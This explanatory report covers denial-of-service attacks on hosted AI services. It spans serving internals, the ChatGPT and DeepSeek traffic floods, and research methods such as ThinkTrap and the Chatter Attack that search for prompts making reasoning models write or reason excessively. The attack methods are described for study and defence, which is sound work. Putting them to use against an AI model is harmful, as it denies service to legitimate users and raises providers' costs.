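# Denial-of-service attacks on hosted AI services, and why reward programmes for security flaws exclude them

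## How a hosted AI service answers requests, and what can be exhausted

A denial-of-service (DoS) attack is an attempt to make a service unusable, or much slower, for its legitimate users by exhausting something the service needs. The attacker doesn't need to steal or alter anything. A hosted AI service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a model that runs on the provider's hardware and that people use over the internet through a website, app or programming interface (API). Such services are exposed in an unusual way because a short request can tie up scarce graphics processors for minutes. Even so, the AI companies that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws mostly don't pay for reports of denial of service.

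### Availability and the attacks on it

Security engineers usually name three aims. Confidentiality means keeping information from people with no right to see it, and integrity means guarding it against improper change or destruction. Denial of service is an attack on the third aim, availability, which a US statute defines as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". NIST, the American standards agency, quotes that definition in its standard FIPS 199, which grades losses of integrity and availability on the same scale, from limited to severe or catastrophic harm, so an outage does not automatically rank below tampering. Vassilev, a NIST researcher, applies the three aims to AI models, where an attacker may disrupt access to a model, make its output wrong, or extract information about its training data.

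*Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, separates denial-of-service (DoS) attacks into two forms by where the traffic comes from. A DoS attack comes from one computer or a handful, while a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack comes from many machines at once, often a botnet of computers that the attacker has taken over. Many machines can send more traffic, and a defender cannot stop them by blocking one address. DoS is also commonly used as the general term for both.

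CISA then sorts the techniques by what they attack: the target's capacity, weaknesses in network protocols, or the processing power of a particular application. For AI services, it is more useful to distinguish just two types. A volumetric attack relies on the amount of traffic or the number of requests. A resource-exhaustion attack uses few requests, each chosen to make the service do far more work than usual. CISA's application attacks are the closest match to resource exhaustion, but they also include some volumetric attacks, such as a flood of ordinary questions to a chatbot. Attackers can combine the two types.

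### From the network edge to the queue

A request first arrives at the network edge, the machines between the internet and the provider's own servers. At Anthropic, this edge includes Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other companies' sites. Cloudflare rejects any ordinary message request above 128 megabytes before it reaches Anthropic's API servers, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. Requests that get through must carry a valid key, which identifies the customer, and must fall within that customer's rate limit. Anthropic's documentation lists separate error codes for these failures but does not state the order of the checks, though the service must identify a customer before it can apply that customer's limit.

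A rate limit is a cap on how many requests or tokens one account or address may use in a given time. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three reasons for these caps: stopping people who flood the API on purpose, keeping one heavy customer from slowing everyone else, and managing the total load. A cap on requests alone would not achieve this, because one request can take thousands of times as much computation as another. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps of 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for a customer on the lowest standard tier using the model Claude Fable 5.2. A customer who sent all 4,000 requests would have an average of 25 output tokens for each, about a sentence, so anyone who wants long answers will reach the token cap long before the request cap.

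Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, so an unexpectedly long answer uses up the allowance only once the work is under way, whereas OpenAI counts the larger of the maximum length the customer asked for and an estimate based on the size of the request. Both companies also restrain sudden growth in use. OpenAI's rule of thumb for customers above a million input tokens a minute is to add no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Both set their limits per organisation, so a person with many accounts has many allowances. Anthropic starts some new customers on lower limits to guard against fraud and abuse.

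A customer who stays within the limit may still not get an answer. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed capacity, and its API returns error 429 when a customer exceeds a limit and 529 when the service is overloaded. OpenAI similarly returns 429 when a customer increases their request rate too quickly and 503 when a model is overloaded. Legitimate users would expect to see the overload codes during a DoS attack, but a popular product launch could also produce them.

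After these checks, the request reaches the serving software. According to *LLM-Emu* (2026), this software sits between the web interface and the low-level code that runs on the graphics processors, and it admits and schedules requests, manages memory and handles the output. The request waits in a queue until the scheduler finds room for it.

### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

Inference means running a trained model to answer a request, and it has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the second, decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as input for the next. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes this loop as running until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Providers also set a maximum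 length, but nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be within that limit.

The stages strain different parts of the hardware. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic. In the standard design, every token of the prompt attends to every earlier one, so that part of the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. A single long prompt can saturate a graphics processor, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026). Decode does little arithmetic per token, but its speed is limited by memory, because for every token the processor must reread the model's parameters and everything it has stored about the conversation so far.

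What the processor has stored is the key-value cache (KV cache). For each token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model needs whenever it processes a later token. Recomputing them at every step would be absurdly slow, so the serving software keeps them in the processor's memory for as long as the request is open. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size. For a model with L layers, H key-value heads in each layer, D numbers per head and b bytes per number, a request that has reached S tokens needs

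2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes,

where the 2 stands for the key and the value. Their worked example is a model of the Llama-3.1-70B type, with 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. That makes 320 kibibytes for every token. A request of 128K tokens (131,072) fills about 40 gibibytes, half the memory of an Nvidia H100 processor, before anyone has made room for the model itself. One hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens approach a tebibyte. Commercial providers seldom publish the numbers that go into this formula for their own models, and compression can bring the total down, so the example shows the scale of the problem and not the memory bill of any particular service.

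The memory a request holds grows in step with its length, but the reading grows faster, because each new token requires another pass over everything before it. With S tokens of prompt and T tokens of answer, the processor reads

T × S + T × (T − 1) / 2

stored token positions in all. Li and colleagues put a 128K-token prompt with a 32K-token answer through this sum and arrive at around 1.5 petabytes of memory traffic. They give 1 to 5 terabytes a second as the memory speed of current processors, so on one processor that reading alone would take somewhere between five minutes and nearly half an hour. Providers split large models over several processors, which shortens the wait and occupies more machines. The same formula also explains why the length of a question is a poor guide to the cost of its answer: a one-line prompt that leads to 32K tokens of output still causes about a ninth of the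 traffic in the example.

### Why strangers share a processor

During decode, reading the model's parameters from memory takes about as long for one user as for thirty. Serving software therefore batches requests, running many users' requests together on the same processors so that each read serves all of them. Giving every user a separate processor would leave most of the provider's arithmetic capacity idle.

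Early systems ran each fixed batch of requests until every answer was finished, so one long answer held up the short ones. Continuous batching, introduced by a system called Orca, removes that delay by letting requests join and leave the batch between tokens. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation* (2025) also credits the technique with making fuller use of processors. Continuous batching matters for security because one user's endless answer no longer blocks another user's short one merely by sharing its batch.

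Requests that run together still share memory. Because an answer's length is not known in advance, the software allocates KV cache space in small blocks as each request grows. Earlier software often reserved space for the longest possible answer and wasted much of it; *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) puts the waste under block allocation below 4% in most cases. All open requests draw on one pool, and the software cannot take a block back while an active request depends on it. According to *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), when demand exceeds the pool, the scheduler can either stop admitting new requests or interrupt a running one, moving its stored results to slower memory or discarding them and computing them again later. Both options can delay a user whose own request was small.

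Requests also share processing time. Every new prompt needs prefill, and users whose answers are still being generated may wait while it runs. If the scheduler prioritises answers already in progress, new requests wait longer. Many systems now split long prompts into chunks and process them between decode steps, which reduces these delays but doesn't eliminate them.

### What can run out

An attack can exhaust bandwidth, the capacity of the network links, at the edge of the service. It can also use up connections, since a server can hold only so many open at once. Both are classic targets of volumetric attacks, on AI services as on any website. Requests then wait in a queue, which can also fill up. A provider can allow a longer queue, but this doesn't help the people at the back if their software gives up before an answer arrives. AI services differ most from ordinary sites in their use of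 processor time and memory, because one request can take so much of either. Money can also run out, even while every machine keeps working. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches "unbounded consumption", an entry in a well-known list of AI application risks by the security organisation OWASP, to both resource exhaustion and economic denial of service.

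Ordinary websites can easily guard against many of these shortages by reusing pages. A news site builds a page once, stores copies near its readers and serves the same copy thousands of times. According to IETF's *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard for this practice, reusing a stored response reduces delay and network load. In a flood of requests for that page, stored copies answer most of them, so the load on the machine that built the page may barely increase.

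This rarely works for generated answers, because people phrase their questions differently and attach different conversation histories, and most services are meant to produce a fresh reply even to a repeated question. Providers save some work through prompt caching. OpenAI keeps the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt, at least 1,024 tokens on its recent models, and reuses it when the same customer sends the same beginning again. This avoids much of the work of processing the prompt, but the model still has to generate the whole answer. OpenAI charges a tenth or a twentieth of the normal input price for the reused part.

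Complete answers can also be stored. Cloudflare sells a gateway that sits between an application and the AI provider and can return a saved reply without running the model. According to Cloudflare's *Caching*, customers must turn the feature on, and by default it works only when the entire request is identical, including the model settings and the customer's credentials. This suits a help page with a fixed set of buttons but does little for a chat window, where any difference in wording sends the request on to the model. Caching can therefore protect an AI company's home page much as it protects a newspaper's, but the model still has to do most of its computation afresh.

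### Disclosure policies, reward programmes and safe harbour

Outsiders find many of the flaws in commercial software. A disclosure policy is an organisation's set of rules for how outsiders may test its systems and report flaws, with or without payment. It typically names the systems they may test, the methods they must avoid, the address for reports and how long they should wait before publishing.

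A reward programme, or bug bounty, pays outsiders for reporting security flaws that meet its rules. Netscape ran an early one for its web browser in 1995. Payments usually rise with the severity of the flaw. Programmes also list exclusions, and an excluded report normally earns nothing, even if the flaw is real and the company later fixes it.

Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its disclosure policy. Researchers want it because testing someone else's computers without permission can be a crime. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, counts impairing the availability of a system as damage, as well as impairing the integrity of data. The promise binds only the company, not prosecutors or other firms whose machines the test disturbs. Researchers who use a method the policy forbids generally cannot rely on it.

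## Traffic floods: ChatGPT in November 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025

OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have each linked a major outage to malicious traffic, OpenAI in November 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025. Neither company published much about the traffic. Other details come from the people who claimed responsibility for one of the attacks, security firms that monitor internet traffic and, in ChatGPT's case, the FBI.

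### How a flood works

Attackers can flood an online service at two levels. A network-layer attack sends raw packets of data to fill the links to a server. Many of these attacks use reflection, in which the attacker sends small queries to public servers, forging the victim's address as the sender, and those servers send much larger replies to the victim. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) describes one variety whose replies are tens to hundreds of times the size of the query.

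An HTTP flood consists of complete web requests like the ones a browser sends. The server has to set up a connection for each request, read it, and often look up an account before it can answer or refuse. Enough requests leave the server with no capacity for real visitors. A flood can succeed without reaching a language model, because if the sign-in page fails, customers can't use the model even though its graphics processors are working normally.

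### ChatGPT, November 2023

On Tuesday 7 November, shortly after OpenAI announced new features, parts of its API were unavailable at times. ChatGPT went down the next morning, shortly before 9:00 Eastern Time, for about 90 minutes, according to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*. The Stack reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, blamed demand for the new features, which he said was "far outpacing our expectations".

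OpenAI's status page, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), shows that the company opened the incident at 12:03 Pacific Time on 8 November and announced a fix 38 minutes later, but the outages kept coming back. At 19:49 OpenAI attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident at 13:21 the next day, a little over 25 hours after opening it. Service was intermittent during that time. Users who couldn't get in saw a message that the platform was at capacity, and OpenAI told CNN that no user information had been compromised, according to Kelly, in *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*.

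OpenAI said the traffic looked like a DDoS attack, but didn't give its volume or origin, or name an attacker. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT and APIs affected by ‘periodic outages’ after DDoS attack* (2023) noted that technical problems had started about 24 hours before the disclosure, and that it wasn't clear whether an attack had caused those too.

A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on Telegram, citing OpenAI's support for Israel. It made further claims in December, when another outage made ChatGPT intermittently unavailable for around 40 minutes. This time the group promised to continue until OpenAI dismissed Tal Broda, its head of research platform, who had posted in support of Israel. OpenAI did not respond when asked about the claims, according to Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* (2023).

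### The US case against Anonymous Sudan

In October 2024 the US government announced charges against two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) names OpenAI as a victim and alleges that on 7 and 8 November 2023 Ahmed Omer or a co-conspirator used the group's server to attack servers controlled by OpenAI, "causing significant disruption" to ChatGPT. It also quotes a Telegram post of 8 November in which the group vowed to force OpenAI to admit that this was a DDoS attack. It separately alleges an attack in January 2024 on the web address of the API for Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

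In *Affidavit*, the FBI agent Peterson gives some of the evidence behind the charges. He searched the group's servers and found records of more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. He then compared attacks launched from the administrator's account with the group's public boasts, and reports matches for many, though not all, of the attacks the affidavit describes, which include the one on OpenAI. According to Peterson, Ahmed Omer admitted in a March 2024 interview to helping run the group and its attack tool. This is much better evidence than a Telegram post, but prosecutors would still have to prove the allegations in court.

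The affidavit also says that Amazon employees who examined attacks on their customers found that the tool's traffic came through open proxies, which are machines set up to forward other people's traffic automatically. Most botnets consist of hacked devices. A victim would often see only the proxies. According to Krebs on Security (2024), the security firm CrowdStrike said the group typically sent bogus requests for data to API endpoints, the addresses where a service's back-end systems receive requests. Anyone could rent the tool for $150 a day.

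Some analysts had suspected a Russian state operation, and *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* described the attack as apparently tied to the Kremlin. Peterson concluded that people based in Sudan led the group, although it sometimes seemed to coordinate with Killnet, a pro-Russian group. There is less agreement about the motive. Krebs on Security reports that the FBI's complaint presented the famous attacks as advertisements for the rental business. However, the US attorney in Los Angeles told The Washington Post, in an article carried by Stars and Stripes (2024), that the motive was mainly ideological, "with financial sprinkled in".

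### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks its app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's chart of free apps. On 27 January the service began to fail. IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025), a copy of the company's status notices, records an API outage of about four hours. IsDown also lists an outage of about two hours that affected both the API and the website. The notices for these outages don't mention an attack.

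DeepSeek opened another incident at 21:33 China time that evening. Less than three hours later, it wrote on its status page that it was temporarily limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks". DeepSeek (2025) said existing users could log in as usual, but heise online's *After cyberattacks* reported that the login, the API and the web interface were all unusable at first. TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service* reported that people trying to join saw a notice saying registration might be busy and telling them to try again. For a time, only people with Chinese mobile numbers could register.

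By 30 January chat was working fairly reliably again, but web search was still off, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek sees partial restoration of services after massive DDoS attack*. DeepSeek reported a fix on 1 February and closed the incident on 8 February, nearly twelve days after opening it. A new period of slow service started the same day and lasted 18 days. This time the company wrote only that it was working hard to optimise the system, according to the notice copied by IsDown.

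DeepSeek's notices never use the term DDoS, though Neowin attributed the term to the company. DeepSeek named no attacker and didn't respond to The Record's question about the source of the attacks, according to *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. All more specific details about the attacks come from Chinese security firms.

NSFOCUS, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, detected three waves against the address of DeepSeek's API on 25, 26 and 27 January, lasting 35 minutes on average, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025). The attackers reflected traffic off the internet's clock servers and a common type of data-storage server. When DeepSeek moved the API to a new address, they followed it and began another round, which NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* takes as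 a sign of a professional team. The timing does not closely match the outage, because the third wave began more than three hours before DeepSeek opened its long incident. Three waves of about half an hour also can't by themselves account for days of disruption.

XLab, a research group at the security company Qianxin, reported a longer campaign. It said the DDoS attacks began on 3 or 4 January and escalated on 27 and 28 January, alongside many attempts to guess passwords. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered these findings under the headline *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*. An IP address identifies the machine that sent the traffic but is little evidence of who was behind it. Anonymous Sudan sent its traffic through other people's proxies, and a flaw in ChatGPT's own crawler, made public in January 2025, could have let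 outsiders direct traffic from OpenAI's servers at other sites.

On 30 January two botnets, RapperBot and HailBot, joined the attack on DeepSeek, and XLab saw the number of attack commands rise more than a hundredfold. XLab thought someone had hired the botnets, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025) examined the two botnets' malware but relied on XLab for the link to DeepSeek, so it doesn't independently confirm that link. Tencent's *Inside the RapperBot DDoS Botnet* recounts how US authorities arrested RapperBot's alleged operator in August 2025, but the arrest doesn't show who might have paid for the attack.

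Two firms with their own monitoring reported DDoS attacks on DeepSeek in late January, so there is little reason to doubt that attacks took place. It is much less clear how much of the disruption they caused, because huge numbers of new users were arriving in the same days. NSFOCUS's *Now Released*, a later review of the year's attacks, says that attackers now time attacks to coincide with product launches and busy hours to hide malicious traffic, and it cites DeepSeek in its discussion of attacks on APIs. Such timing would make it harder for anyone, including DeepSeek, to distinguish disruption caused by attacks from disruption caused by new users.

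### Filtering at the network edge

A company can defend against floods by placing a much larger network in front of its servers. Cloudflare runs filters in more than 330 cities, with a total capacity of 500 terabits a second. Traffic from a botnet spread over many countries enters this network at many points, so each site handles only part of it. The filters drop packets that match an attack and pass the rest to the customer. They have to work automatically because most attacks end within ten minutes, before an engineer could read the alert and respond.

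HTTP floods are harder to filter because each request may look legitimate. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) breaks down how Cloudflare recognised them. Nearly 70% came from botnets it already knew, often because they had attacked other customers. About 20% came from fake or automated browsers or had suspicious technical details. The remaining tenth included attacks on login pages and "cache busting", in which attackers vary their requests so that they can't be answered with stored copies of a page.

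The provider's own servers check API keys and reject requests without a valid one, so the edge mostly protects those servers. It is less effective against a customer with a valid account who sends a few requests that each need a lot of computation, because the traffic volume is not unusual.

Cloudflare's counts give an idea of how much traffic these filters handle. They include only attacks on its own network, which protects more than 20% of the web, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the subject. The table compares its report on the first half of 2026 with its report on the third quarter (Cloudflare, 2026).

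| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network-layer attacks | 23.2 million | 18.2 million |
| Network-layer attacks per hour | about 5,300 | about 8,200 |
| HTTP requests blocked as DDoS | 29.64 trillion | 14.4 trillion |
| Network-layer attacks above 1 terabit a second | 935 | 251 |
| Network-layer attacks that ended within ten minutes | 90.6% | 96% |

The number of network-layer attacks rose sharply, while HTTP floods continued at about the same rate as in the first half of the year. The largest attacks became rarer after police dismantled four big botnets early in the year. Even a small attack of 100 megabits a second can overwhelm an unprotected server.

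Neither of the 2026 reports gives a separate figure for AI companies, but the 2025 reports say a little more about them. Yoachimik and Pacheco write that HTTP attack traffic against a sample of leading generative AI services rose by as much as 347% month over month in September 2025. That is about four and a half times the previous month's level, but they don't give that level, so readers can't tell from the figure whether the attacks were large. They mention that month's public debate about AI alongside the spike but don't show that the two were connected. For the fourth quarter, Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* lists generative AI providers among the customers "heavily targeted" by the very largest attacks, behind telecommunications companies. One attack that quarter reached 31.4 terabits a second and lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare says its systems blocked it automatically.

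Publicly confirmed floods on AI services in 2026 are hard to find, and AI companies may absorb many without telling anyone. *Bluesky Hit by Second Major DDoS Attack in Months* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports hours of disruption in August, but Bluesky is a social network, not an AI service. In October, *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, 2026) reported a "huge attack" on ChatGPT involving more than 15,000 accounts. This turned out to be distillation, an attempt to copy the model's abilities from its answers, so the attackers needed ChatGPT to keep working.

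### Why an outage is not evidence of an attack

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about an hour and a half of each other. Claude began returning errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT followed at about 14:43. The timing could easily suggest a coordinated attack on American AI.

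The companies gave ordinary explanations. Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue and said the impact had ended by 16:16. OpenAI found a routing error and fixed it in about half an hour, but later had a second period of errors. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to the partners who use it, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). No one has shown a common cause. Some users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident.

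AI services fail often enough for such coincidences to happen. The internet-measurement company Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints on Downdetector, Ookla's outage-tracking site. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports 51 such days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. That is about one day in seven for the average service, though Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The increase partly reflects growth, since a service that gains many users also gains complaints. Even so, if serious disruptions are this common and confirmed floods are rare, an outage alone is only weak evidence of an attack.

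Even the people who run a service can misread a surge in traffic. The Stack recalls that OpenAI's engineers mistook the rush of real users at ChatGPT's launch for a DDoS attack. In November 2023, Altman attributed a surge to real users when it was at least partly an attack. Claude 2 also had problems the same day, but the cause is unknown.

A claim of responsibility does not prove that an attack caused an outage. Anonymous Sudan often backed its claims with reports from Check Host, a service that tests whether a website is responding, but these reports don't show why a site is down. In March 2024 the group posted a screenshot of a Facebook outage among its boasts about other attacks. Peterson later heard from a third party that the outage had an internal cause.

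Official explanations can also be wrong. In *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, Andriani (2026) complains that each of a series of recent outages has an explanation, and asks for better ones. His company tests defences against DDoS attacks, so he has an interest in raising suspicion, but there is a precedent for it. According to the indictment, Anonymous Sudan accused Microsoft in June 2023 of passing off an attack as a technical issue. Microsoft employees later told Peterson that attacks that month had caused outages and millions of dollars in losses. Traffic records or logs from the attackers' servers could settle such disputes. The reports on 3 September contain neither, so the companies' accounts of routing and infrastructure faults remain the best available explanation.

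## Prompts that make a model write or reason far too long

An attacker can exhaust a service with few requests by making each answer very long. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the field by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), such requests are well formed and of ordinary size, so they often get past filters that count or measure requests.

### How an answer ends

At each step of an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving software picks one, usually with some randomness. The answer ends when the software picks a special end token or the answer reaches the maximum length. Each token takes computation to generate, so an answer ten times as long needs at least ten times as much computation for decoding.

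A change in the odds of stopping has a large effect. Suppose the chance of picking the end marker is the same, q, at every step, and the maximum length is R tokens. The average length is then

(1 − (1 − q)^R) / q.

If a model has a 1 in 500 chance of stopping at each token and a maximum of 16,384 tokens, its answers average 500 tokens. If an attacker lowers the chance to 1 in 5,000, the average rises to about 4,800. At 1 in 50,000 it is about 14,000, and most answers reach the maximum. In a real model the chance changes with every token, but Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chatter Attack* that if it never rises above a fixed value, the same calculation with that value gives a minimum for the average remaining length.

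An input can make a model less likely to produce the marker that ends its output by setting a task that takes many steps, pushing the model into repeating itself, or including odd strings of words found by automated search. Some of these searches need the model's parameters, which many commercial providers keep secret. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReasoningBomb* that these searches also tend to produce gibberish, which simple filters can spot.

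### Sponge examples

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues looked for inputs that make a model use as much energy and time as possible. They noticed that two inputs of the same length can need very different amounts of computation. One reason is that models split unfamiliar words into more tokens. A typing error in one 16-letter word raised its count from four tokens to seven. Another reason is that a translation model writes until it produces an end marker, so some inputs lead to much longer outputs, which compounds the effect of the extra input tokens.

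The researchers found their inputs by a kind of selective breeding. A program kept the slowest inputs, combined and altered them, and tested again. On the researchers' own hardware, the worst inputs raised the energy use and running time of language models by up to about 30 times. The effect on image models was smaller. Even random characters took more computation to process than natural sentences, so an attacker could do some damage without searching for the worst inputs.

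Shumailov and colleagues then tested a live service, Microsoft's Azure translator. With inputs of only 50 characters, they raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, and the translator returned thousands of characters. The 6,000-fold increase depends partly on how quickly the service normally answered. They assumed no rate limit and sent about 200,000 requests, one at a time to keep the load down. They measured the delay to their own requests, not to other users' requests. They reported the problem to Microsoft.

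### What reasoning models changed

A translation has a natural length, roughly that of its source. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, have much more freedom, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. The number of steps depends on how the model interprets the question, so a short puzzle can lead to tens of thousands of tokens. Liu and colleagues approximate the cost of a request as

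cost ≈ κ × (prompt tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens),

where κ is the average cost of a token. On hard problems, reasoning makes up most of the total.

Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that lead other models to reason for as long as possible. They compared the puzzles with simple factual questions and with problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The table shows the average number of tokens that each of five of their ten target models wrote, and the average for all ten.

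| | Simple questions | Competition maths | Attack puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 195 | 3,738 | 4,148 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| All ten models | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning stage, wrote about a fifth as much in response to the puzzles as DeepSeek-R1. Across all ten models, the puzzles produced 16 times as many tokens as simple questions but only 1.6 times as many as competition maths. Claude 4.5 produced about two and a half times as many tokens for the puzzles as for competition maths, and GPT-5 about three times as many. Many customers use reasoning models for hard problems, so a provider can't treat long reasoning as a sign of an attack.

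### ThinkTrap

An outsider who wants to slow a commercial model can usually send it text and read the reply, but can't look inside it. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a search method for this situation that measures only the length of the reply.

Such a search is difficult because swapping one word may transform the length of the answer or leave it the same, so a program can't easily tell whether it is getting closer. There are also far too many possible prompts to try them all. ThinkTrap therefore searches among short lists of numbers instead of words. A fixed formula expands each list into a longer one that stands for a whole prompt, and the program replaces this with the nearest real words from the vocabulary of a publicly available model. It sends the resulting text, which doesn't have to make sense, to the target, counts the tokens in the reply and moves its next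 guesses towards the lists that produced the longest replies.

In the summer of 2025, Li and colleagues tried the search on eight models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral's Magistral, an OpenAI model that the paper calls "GPT-o4", DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's version of R1, a small DeepSeek model based on Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.2, and Lumimaid. They ran each search five times, with a budget of between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Magistral, DeepSeek-R1 and the small DeepSeek model, the search needed only 10,000 tokens and a few minutes to find a prompt that produced an answer of more than 4,000 tokens. On the other four, it needed up to 100,000 tokens and less than an hour. ThinkTrap generally produced longer answers than four older methods, including sponge examples, though sponge examples did better on Llama 3.2 when the budget was very small.

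These lengths are less dramatic than they look. Li and colleagues cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, so they couldn't tell whether a model would have stopped soon afterwards or gone on indefinitely. For a reasoning model, 4,000 tokens isn't unusual. DeepSeek-R1 generated more than 18,000 on ordinary competition maths in tests by Liu and colleagues. The result is more surprising for Llama 3.2, a small model without a reasoning stage.

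Li and colleagues also sent other models the prompts they had found for a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Models trained on the same output often wrote long answers too, but unrelated models mostly wrote fewer than 800 tokens. An attacker would probably need to search for new prompts for each target.

To measure the loss of service, Li and colleagues attacked their own machines. In one test, they ran a model with 8 billion parameters on four consumer graphics cards and sent it ten attack prompts a minute, with a maximum of 32,768 tokens per answer. Each prompt kept the server working for about four minutes, so about 40 requests were open at once, each with a growing KV cache. Memory use on the fullest card rose from less than 4 gigabytes to 8. After about 80 prompts the memory ran out, and many requests failed or timed out. The server then answered some requests very slowly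 until it crashed again.

The paper's main results are a hundredfold increase in response time and a fall in throughput to 1% of normal. According to the introduction, these came from a server with 16 Ascend processors that received five prompts a minute. The evaluation instead describes the four consumer cards at ten prompts a minute and a server with eight Ascend processors, so it is unclear which machine produced these results.

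### The Chatter Attack

Many earlier attacks try to control the whole answer by forcing a long repetition or making the end marker unlikely at every step. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, one unexpected token can spoil the effect. The Chatter Attack concentrates on the first few words. It searches for a string that, placed before an ordinary question, makes a reasoning model open with a phrase expressing doubt. Such phrases are easy to trigger because they are common in normal reasoning, and they tend to lead to more rechecking. The search also favours strings that keep the model's attention on the opening phrase later in the answer and keep it uncertain about its next token, so that it doesn't settle on a result.

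Miao and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters on 100 grade-school maths problems. Its answers normally averaged 424 tokens and took 4.7 seconds. With the attack string in front, they averaged 13,346 tokens, 31.5 times as many, and took 105 seconds. A second version of the search, which doesn't use the model's parameters, reached 7,847 tokens. The share of correct answers fell from 99% to 70% under the stronger attack, mainly because long answers often hit the length limit before giving a result. The attack had less effect on two larger reasoning models. Answers grew 3.3 times longer for QwQ-32B and 7.8 times longer for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

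Miao and colleagues then ran the 7-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A800 processor and sent it 20 requests a minute. When 10% of these, or two a minute, were attack queries, the wait for the first token doubled or tripled, and output fell from about 80 tokens a second to less than 60. At 1%, or one attack query every five minutes, they report only "noticeable fluctuations" in response time, without giving a figure.

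The waits were short despite these multiples. In a separate test of defences on a similar server, the first token took 40 milliseconds to arrive under attack and 22 without it, a difference no user would notice. The slower output is easier to notice. If the rate is the speed at which each user receives text, as its size suggests, a 424-token answer would take about seven seconds instead of a little over five. The attack filled only about 17% of the memory set aside for the KV cache, so this server was far from running out. Miao and colleagues raised the share of attack traffic as far as 100% and saw severe congestion at higher shares.

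### Comparing attacks

The papers use different models, length limits and measures, which makes it hard to say which attack is worse. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, propose a common benchmark. Its main measure is the over-generation factor,

OGF = L / C,

where L is the number of tokens the model writes and C is its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. They call an answer a stall if it reaches the length limit without an end marker. They also count how often answers reach one, two or four times the context window, because a few enormous answers can distort an average.

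The benchmark compares two attackers. The first evolves short strings of English words, much as Shumailov and colleagues evolved their inputs. On Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, its strings gave an average OGF of 1.39, compared with 0.96 for asking for endless babble, 0.51 for random words and 0.27 for ordinary instructions. The second is a small neural network that learns by trial and error to write text that leads to very long answers. It reached 2.70 on Phi-3, and 46% of its attempts stalled.

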